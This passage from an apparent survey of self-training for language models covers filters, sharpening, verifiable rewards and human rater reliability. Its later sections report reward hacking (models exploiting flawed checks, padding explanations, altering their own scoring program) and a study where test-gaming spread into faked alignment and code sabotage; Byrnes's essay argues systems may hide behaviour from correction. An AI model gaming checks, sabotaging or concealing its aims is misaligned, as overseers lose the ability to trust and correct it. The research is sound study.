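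Feng and colleagues then trained new models on up to 10 million of these machine-written solutions. Without any checking, even 10 million solutions produced a model worse than the one that wrote them. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. To study imperfect checks, they kept every correct solution and let through a fixed share of the wrong ones, chosen at random. The new model overtook the old one once $p_*$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to letting through just over half of the wrong solutions.

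At that point about 32% of the training examples were correct, compared with 20% without checking. The training set had to improve considerably just for the model to break even, because training on machine-written solutions itself lost some accuracy. The second term of the Price equation represents this loss, which selection has to outweigh. The covariance identity alone leaves out that term, so it implies that any improvement in the training set should produce a better model.

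Their last experiment used news summaries, for which no exact check exists. A version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, trained on one eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with human summaries, and then summarised all the articles. Feng and colleagues selected among these summaries in several ways:

- Comparing each summary's words with those of the human summary and keeping the closest eighth produced a better model than training on the entire human-written set. The same word-overlap measure also graded the final models, so some of this gain may reflect the measure more than the quality of the summaries.
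- Keeping the summaries that Llama-3 found most probable worked about as well as picking at random, although Llama-3 was the better summariser.
- Keeping the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most probable produced a model better than the original.

Self-selection worked in the summary task but not in the eigenvalue task, where the model could not recognise its best attempts. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to what each procedure selected. In the eigenvalue task, the model chose among several answers to the same question. In the summary task, it chose among articles, each with one summary, and favoured those that were easy to learn from. Many of these articles were not in its original training set. The filter therefore improved the choice of articles without the model having to tell a good summary from a bad one of the same article.

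## Theory: whether the filter limits how far a model can improve

Selection stops changing a model once all its outputs get the same score. In the 2022 post about short stories, harsimony claimed generally that a model improves only until the filter can no longer tell its outputs apart. Progress should speed up at first, because a better model writes more good stories for the filter to find. It should then level off when whoever is choosing can't tell very good stories from excellent ones, so if people choose, the limit is how well they can judge the stories.

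That limit is not sharp, because small preferences compound over many rounds. Even if raters chose an excellent story over a very good one only 51% of the time, a hundred rounds of exponential weighting would multiply the odds of the model producing an excellent story rather than a very good one by about 55. Strictly, the limit applies only where raters do no better than chance. In practice, any trait that sways raters more strongly, such as length, would grow much faster over the same hundred rounds.

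### Where new information comes from

The pseudonymous essayist gwern argued in a comment on harsimony's post that the filter matters less than the source of new information. The Go programs AlphaGo and MuZero have no obvious filter, yet they keep improving as their developers add computing power. The rules of Go determine everything there is to learn about the game, so a program that can apply them can learn new things by playing itself.

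Translation is different. OpenAI made a small version of GPT-3 much better at French by fine-tuning it on translations written by a large version. gwern argues that these simple sentences contained too little French to teach the language. In his view, the small model had already learned the French but didn't reliably identify which task the prompt called for, and fine-tuning fixed that. This gain comes only once, because further practice can't reveal the gender of a French noun if the original training data gave no hint of it.

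In a later essay, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, gwern estimates how much information a person's choice adds. Picking one output from 1,024 adds at most 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1024$. By the same reckoning, choosing the better of two outputs adds at most one bit, and a pass/fail verdict adds about 0.7 bits when a fifth of outputs pass. A hand-coded check therefore provides no more information per verdict than a rater, but it can deliver millions of verdicts cheaply. The essay also distinguishes information from computation. The rules of chess determine the best move, but finding it takes a long search. A model trained on a search program's moves gains some of the benefit without repeating the search.

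harsimony answered that in self-play the opponent is the filter, because wins and losses separate good strategies from bad ones. Against an opponent that moves at random, a model soon wins every game. Against a superhuman opponent, a beginner loses every game. In both cases the result is predictable and carries no information, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. A copy of the model is a better opponent because it is about equally strong and improves at the same pace.

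gwern agreed that methods which use only the final result would stall, but pointed out that a model can also learn from the moves. A game against a superhuman player supplies about 80 examples of excellent moves, however badly the model loses. Self-training on filtered outputs uses only the score, so harsimony's account fits it well. Go also shows that a hand-coded rule can avoid a human ceiling, because the rule for deciding who won states the whole goal and stays correct at every level of play. Nobody has such a rule for short stories.

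### Rewards from consequences in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system's performance usually has an impenetrable ceiling if it is trained on ratings from people who don't see the consequences of the actions they rate. They call this prejudgement. For example, an expert might judge a cake from its recipe without tasting it. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the rater undervalues.

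They propose grounded rewards instead, which measure effects in the environment. A language tutor's reward could be its students' exam results, and a health assistant's could combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. One existing example they give is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

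Grounded rewards differ from explicit filters. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward without applying a written criterion. Checking whether an output matches an expert's answer is an explicit filter, but Silver and Sutton warn that it can pass on the expert's errors. A system trained on expert answers 300 years ago might have learned Newtonian mechanics, and checking its outputs against those answers could not have corrected the errors in that theory.

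AlphaProof supports Silver and Sutton's case only for mathematics, where a program can check a whole proof. In other fields, consequences often take much longer to observe. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning systems, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a measured consequence may still differ from what people want. Silver and Sutton imagine a system that helps a user get fitter and is rewarded based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes points out that a capable system could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or lengthen the user's sleep with drugs.

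Silver and Sutton expect users to correct such faults by reporting how satisfied they are. These reports would adjust how the reward combines the measurements. Byrnes grants that developers can find and fix bad rewards in today's systems, but he expects this to fail once a system plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. He supports this mostly with argument rather than experiment. He also argues that the proposed rewards leave out empathy and the wish to follow norms, which lead most people to care about others for their own sake. Language models pick up some of that behaviour by imitating human writing, but a system that learned mainly from rewards would not.

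Another reply, the personal blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward*, accepts the need for grounded signals but objects that a reward-centred account leaves out what people learn from one another through language. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues had already challenged an earlier paper in which Silver, Sutton and two co-authors argued that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence.

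### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

Human preferences are useful when nobody knows how to measure the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would struggle to define success at either task from a robot's sensor readings, but most people can watch two attempts and say which is better. Christiano and colleagues used about 900 such comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, in less than an hour.

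The person comparing the attempts did not need to know how to control the robot. Preference training is therefore limited by what people can recognise as good, which is often well above what they can do. Silver and Sutton's objection still applies when a good strategy looks bad until its results are known.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because somebody has to decide which measurements count as fitness, and Silver and Sutton's scheme ranks users' satisfaction above the measurements. People can also judge an action after its consequences are known. Even then they can be mistaken, and training for human approval can make a model better at misleading the people who judge it.

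### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much selection can add when a model judges its own outputs. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s outputs, and let $f[w]$ be the distribution of those outputs after the judge's scores have reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap} = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

For a single prompt, this is the covariance identity with quality as the trait. The lenient check described earlier raised the correct share from 20% to 70%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible. Here the largest possible gain is 80 points, so the relative gap is about 62%.

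Measuring the gap before fine-tuning separates the filter's contribution from side effects of training. In one experiment, two models improved more than the selected data could explain, because fine-tuning had also taught them the required answer format.

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which had received no post-training. Each model wrote 128 responses per prompt and judged each response once. Depending on the method, the score was the probability the model assigned to "Correct", a grade it gave after some reasoning, or the result of a knockout tournament between responses. The researchers used answer keys to measure the responses' true quality.

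On two sets of mathematics problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing under nearly every method. When the model reasoned before giving a grade from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training, but the absolute gap showed no similar trend. A strong model has fewer errors left to remove, and those errors are harder to spot. When one model judged another's outputs, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, as the ceiling argument predicts.

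Two other tasks gave very different results. The table shows the accuracy of three Qwen-2 models and the gap in percentage points. For trivia, it uses the better of two thresholds.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

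Song and colleagues suggest that checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, which fits gwern's point about French nouns. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, but only the largest models could check even 4 × 4 grids well enough to benefit.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the trivia result. The study fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tracked whether each model could state a fact and whether it could judge a statement of it. The models learned to judge facts before they could state them, and this gap usually closed with more training. Selection might therefore help with half-learned facts, although the experiment didn't train models on filtered outputs. Self-checking was also unreliable after a fact changed, because models trained to replace an old answer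 with a new one stated the new answer but accepted both as correct.

Song and colleagues then ran several rounds of self-training on grade-school mathematics, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at all within many. Their answers had become less varied, and they may have settled on wrong answers to some questions.

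A model that judges itself is both the filter and the only source of information, so harsimony's and gwern's accounts both predict that its progress will level off. This case therefore doesn't show which account is right.

### Sharpening what the model already rates highly

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) explains how a model can improve without outside information. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a finished response, but finding the most probable response can be intractable. Self-training does part of that search in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters, a process the paper calls sharpening.

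In the simplest version, the score is the model's own log-probability, $r(y) = \log p(y)$. Substituting this into the RLHF solution gives

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\log p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Training thus raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Squaring the probabilities raises the right answer's share to 56%, and taking the fourth power raises it to 92%. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and each of three other wrong answers 10%, squaring raises the right answer's share only to 32%, and taking the fourth power reduces it to 24%.

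*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses when sharpening turns from helpful to harmful. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance of a correct response at power $\alpha$, and let $\delta(\alpha)$ be the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha),$$

so a little more sharpening helps only while correct responses are, on average, the more probable ones.

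To see how often this holds, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the response to which each model assigned the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved performance in the cases they tried. The eigenvalue model in Feng and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample, since its probabilities did not identify its accurate attempts. Huang and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning on selected samples works if the original model assigns enough probability to good responses. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid that requirement.

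*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that, under ideal conditions, self-training neither sharpens nor flattens a model in expectation, as the covariance identity implies when all the weights are equal. In its experiments, most of the sharpening came from training on the same samples more than once, and the rest came from a common sampling rule that excludes the least probable tokens.

Deliberate sharpening can produce large gains. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a method that trains a model towards the raised-power distribution without reference answers. On three mathematics tests, it scored 3.8 to 5.4 points higher than GRPO with an answer check, given the same starting model and training budget. Applying it after GRPO raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so GRPO had not brought out everything the model could already do. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL,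 and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which sampling from the sharpened distribution, without training, rivalled strong reinforcement learning. Some models also improve when trained on random or wrong rewards, which suggests that they already had the ability.

Some gains are harder to explain as sharpening, because concentrating probability on a model's existing answers should not, on average, produce correct answers to problems it never solves. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports such gains on competition problems that the model had practised without seeing the answers. Among problems that the original model never solved in its samples, the share solved within 32 attempts rose by 33 points.

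An answer with a 1% chance of appearing will be absent from 32 samples about 72% of the time, so the model may have been able to solve some of these problems from the start. But the pattern held when the researchers sorted the problems using a separate set of samples. Training on one problem may also teach the model a method that works on another, and calculations that treat each prompt separately leave this out.

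### Self-judgement compared with an answer key

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared training on a model's own judgements with training on an answer key, using logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. It solved 44.1% after three rounds of training on its own judgements and 46.6% after a single round with the key. Its best result without the key was 44.8%, from working through easy puzzles before hard ones, and its best with the key was 53.3%. A 12-billion-parameter model came much closer to its result with the key, solving 52.8% by revising its answers in response to its own criticism, compared with 53.6% with the key.

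Developers can also train a model to judge better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. They tested how accurately each model judged another model's solutions. Training to solve changed this accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve them. A model's own filter can therefore improve, but here the improvement depended on outside information, because the labels came from an answer key.

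## Training experiments with hand-coded checks

Checking outputs against an answer key produced large gains as early as 2022, with models far weaker than today's.

### Gains from STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Even with worked examples in its prompt, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. One round of STaR raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right, while a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%.

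They also used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The gain on GSM8K was large relative to the starting score, but the final model still failed nine problems in ten. STaR also needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

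Singh and colleagues applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Training on model-written solutions also gave higher accuracy than training on human-written ones, in a comparison that used about 5,000 MATH problems and one solution per problem from each source. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

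Further rounds of training helped on MATH but hurt on APPS. The largest model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. On APPS, a second round lowered accuracy on new problems, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH. Even a perfectly accurate check would not prevent overfitting, because a correct answer passes whether the model has learned a method or memorised the problem.

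By 2026 developers mostly used hand-coded checks inside reinforcement learning, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi write that DeepSeek-R1 popularised RLVR and that it underpins most open reasoning models. But of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

The concentration on Qwen models matters because some of them improve under almost any reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test when trained with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama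 model. A gain for this model on this test is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the filter.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer keeps bad reasoning whenever the answer is right, which happens more often when the answer is easy to guess. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If GPT-J had reasoned soundly on 21% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 36.6%, as it did before training, and 43% of the rationales that passed the check would have come from lucky guesses. Nobody measured the true share. For addition problems, the share is probably tiny, because a mistake in the working nearly always makes the sum wrong.

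Zelikman and colleagues found several kinds of bad rationale behind correct CommonsenseQA answers. Some made statements related to the question that gave no reason for the answer. Others described what the answer must be like and then asserted that the chosen option fitted. Drawing more varied samples made the problem worse. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

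Singh and colleagues sampled with similar variety and still got good results. PaLM 2 was a much stronger model, so a larger share of its correct answers may have come from sound reasoning.

Some evidence also suggests that STaR improved the reasoning itself. Zelikman and colleagues chose 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales for ten questions each. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's than the reverse, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. They also preferred the trained model's rationales to human-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get people to write good rationales, not as evidence that GPT-J reasoned as well as people. The workers judged how well a rationale seemed to justify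 the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the reasoning was valid.

### Drift towards easy problems

Filtering by correctness also skews the training set towards easy questions. If a model solves one question 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, eight attempts at each will produce an average of 7.2 correct solutions to the easy question and 0.4 to the hard one. The hard question has a 66% chance of getting no correct solutions.

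Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, measured this drift by running self-training with an answer check on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With only one or two attempts per question, three of the four ended up worse on GSM8K than after ordinary fine-tuning on human solutions. With more attempts, they improved, mostly in the early rounds, and stopped improving after the third round.

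The selected solutions came disproportionately from the easier levels of MATH. They were also shorter than the human solutions and contained fewer unusual words and phrases. Ding and colleagues call this loss of hard and unusual examples "tail narrowing". To test whether it caused the plateau, they added a human solution for every question the model had failed to solve. This improved the results at every number of attempts.

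They then compared ways of getting the model to solve more hard questions itself. The table shows results for Llama3-8B after four rounds. Coverage is the share of training questions with at least one accepted solution, and accuracy is the average on three mathematics datasets used in training.

| Method | Attempts (millions) | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human solutions only | – | – | 37.3% |
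| Eight attempts per question | 0.24 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 attempts on hard questions | 1.26 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer as a hint | 0.31 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full human solution as a hint | 0.29 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| First steps of the human solution as a hint | 0.32 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Showing the model the whole solution covered nearly every question but produced a weaker model than showing it only the first steps, so coverage alone does not explain the results. Ding and colleagues noticed that models given the full solution tended to skip steps in the solutions they wrote, which the check accepted because the answers were right. Hints can therefore bring poor reasoning into the training set along with the hard questions they recover. Hints based on human solutions also add outside information, so these gains do not come from better selection alone.

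Singh and colleagues limited the drift with fewer resources by keeping at most ten correct solutions per problem. With 32 attempts per MATH problem, as they used, this cap would reduce the imbalance in the example above from 18:1 to about 6:1. Their largest gains came on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

### Exact match and partial credit

The number of possible scores also affects what a model learns. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO with groups of five attempts and compared three rewards:

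- Exact match gives 1 if the answer agrees word for word with a reference answer after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise.
- Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" scores 0.8.
- The last reward is token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any answer in the right format.

They trained three runs with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested the models on seven question sets. All the scores below are exact-match accuracy, which the exact-match reward directly trains for. Each is the best result within the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

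| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Token-F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Token-F1 with minimum | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The likely explanation is that exact match often gives every attempt in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. Early in training, about 5% of attempts matched exactly. If every question had that chance of success, 77% of groups of five would contain no match. Partial credit still ranks the wrong answers in such a group. Jayadas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they did not record how much the rewards varied within groups.

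On questions that required several facts, the model trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the minimum. All three models did best when they finished after two searches, and in those attempts the exact-match model answered slightly better than the others. Exact match gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so it does less to encourage the model to stop searching and answer.

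If the rewards made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that exact match would come last in all three seeds, and an 11% chance that one of the rewards would. Jayadas and colleagues also selected the best checkpoints on the same questions they used to report the scores, and only the gap in seed 44 clearly exceeds the noise this introduces. The exact-match run in that seed later rose to 31.8% over a full pass through the data, so the model may just learn more slowly with exact match. The ranking may also not hold for larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which token-F1 did worse than exact match because the models trained with it stopped giving answers.

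### Reward hacking of hand-coded checks

Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately gave a check flaws that a model could exploit. With a sound check, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the check also accepted answers containing the word "python", and to 64.3% when it accepted any response opening with "Certainly". The model did not learn a trick that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trick raised the reward and how often the model used it before training.

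Hand-coded checks can also have accidental flaws. In one logic benchmark, the model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the check tests only whether its answer produces the correct labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels case by case instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. After about 250 steps, the reward kept rising while true performance stalled. A stricter check designed to reject such lists kept reward and true performance close together.

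A hand-coded check can accept many wrong outputs without much harm to training. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accept about 15% of the programs that a fuller set of tests rejects. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new tasks. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

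The risk rises when a model can alter the program that scores it. In one set of experiments, two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. In another test, six models first trained on another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained such hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify a small amount of cheating in the starting data, though it did not do so in most of these models.

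### Seven ways to degrade an exact check

In most of these experiments, nobody can compute the true quality of every output, so it is hard to tell how each flaw in a check affects training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute it. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the model has to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations, a program can work out exactly which features those are.

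Let $P$ be the share of cited features that really matter and $R$ the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. The exact score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against this check and against seven degraded versions of it. They computed the exact score throughout but did not train on it. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on rules it had not seen.

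Before training, they also measured each check's selection error by running it on pairs of explanations of different quality and counting how often it selected the worse one. Choosing at random would give a selection error of 0.5. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Check used in training | Selection error | Score reported by the check at the end | True score on new rules |
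|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.504 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Share of necessary features cited | 0.132 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Each citation misread 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Each citation misread 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
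| Each citation misread 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules, with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Citations read by a model judge | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit, on the training rules.

Training with two of the checks led the model to pad its explanations. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others. The cited features settle the decision and include every necessary one, so the explanation gets full marks on both checks. Its exact score is 0.55, because the other five features are irrelevant. In the runs that rewarded settling the decision, the average number of cited features rose from 5–6 to 7–9.

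The decision-only check failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The final answer was right throughout, but the quality of the reasons stayed slightly below where it started.

Random misreading at 15% lowered the true score about as much as padding did. The model ended below its starting point, which is worse than the simple theory of random errors predicts. But each explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate affects about 80% of explanations. The noisy check gave low scores, which would at least have given a developer some warning, while the checks that encouraged padding gave nearly perfect scores.

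The outdated rules and the merged features did little harm because they usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO-style training depends on these rankings much more than on the level of the scores. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the pattern as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where damage is the loss in true score compared with training on the exact check, $s$ is the selection error on the training rules, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for checks that score explanations too generously on average and 0.77 for checks that score them too harshly. For the same amount of misranking, a generous check therefore did more than twice the damage.

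Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the first set of runs, and its numbers did not carry over to a second implementation. In that implementation, the check that tested only whether the cited features settled the decision still did damage in all ten runs, by a clear margin in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. With one weaker model, padding did significant damage only after more initial training had improved the model at the task. Several results in the table come from a single run, and all of them concern one kind of task.

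### Wider effects of gaming coding tests

In these experiments, the harm appeared on the task that the check scored. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied whether learning to game coding tests changes a model in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to game tests, through either additional training documents or its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, which they selected because the tests could be gamed.

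In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learned to game the tests used to reward it in training, and its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tasks in ways the tests had not directly rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant on the study's own code, it attempted sabotage in 12% of cases.

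The experiment shows that such a spread can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. The researchers gave the model information about the exploits in advance and chose tasks where those exploits worked.

After ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better, including preventing the gaming and using a wider variety of situations in safety training.

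In the remaining measure, inoculation prompting, the training prompt states that gaming the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to game them, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that, without this permission, every rewarded exploit is also an example of the model doing something it has learned is wrong, so training strengthens a general tendency to do wrong things. With permission, gaming the tests would no longer be an example of that tendency. The resulting code is no better, since the model still passes tests without solving the task.

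### Tests that reject good work

Hand-coded checks also reject correct outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, nearly everything that rule-based mathematics checkers accept is correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, most often rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. Training gave a final score of 54.5 with those errors corrected and 51.8 otherwise. A model can also learn to avoid wrongful rejection, as one did by answering in Chinese when a check rejected correct answers in English.

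Software tests can have the same fault. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that scores a model's repair by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

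The same benchmark also has tests that are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the problems in a sample, an automated attacker given repeated attempts found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

Both findings concern a benchmark and not a training set, so they do not show how many training tasks have similar flaws.

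## Studies of human raters: what their preferences reward

An implicit filter has no written rule to inspect, so researchers look for its faults in the choices that raters make.

### How raters make their judgements

The procedure varies considerably between public datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions and vote between two responses, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced that dataset, argues that a model's ordinary responses to one prompt are too alike to reveal differences in taste, so the researchers deliberately generated dissimilar ones. In the dataset, 66% of the comparisons are in languages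 other than English, and 2,582 prompts have judgements from at least ten people each.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers pairs of news summaries, product descriptions or how-to guides and asked them to score each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Raters earned £0.30 per pair, a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on a prompt and two outputs. A separate group was paid £0.60 per pair to check the same outputs for ten kinds of error, which left them under three minutes per pair.

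Raters' choices can also be affected by things unrelated to quality. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people vote on models' answers, and lists writing style, an answer's opening words and response speed as possible influences. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters who got responses one after another strongly favoured the later one.

### How often raters agree

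Two people who choose between two outputs at random will agree half the time. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared responses from two models agreed nearly 80% of the time, a little more often than the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people agreed only 53% of the time when they compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings and bullet points. Agreement on creative writing was also near chance in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which warns that a majority vote then depends mostly on who happened to be in the sample.

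For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. *Same Words, Different Judgments* puts it at 0.24 for one person rating text. If $k$ people rate each output, the reliability of their average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

which gives 0.49 for three raters and 0.74 for nine. By the study's own reckoning, moderate reliability costs three times as much annotation and good reliability nine times as much.

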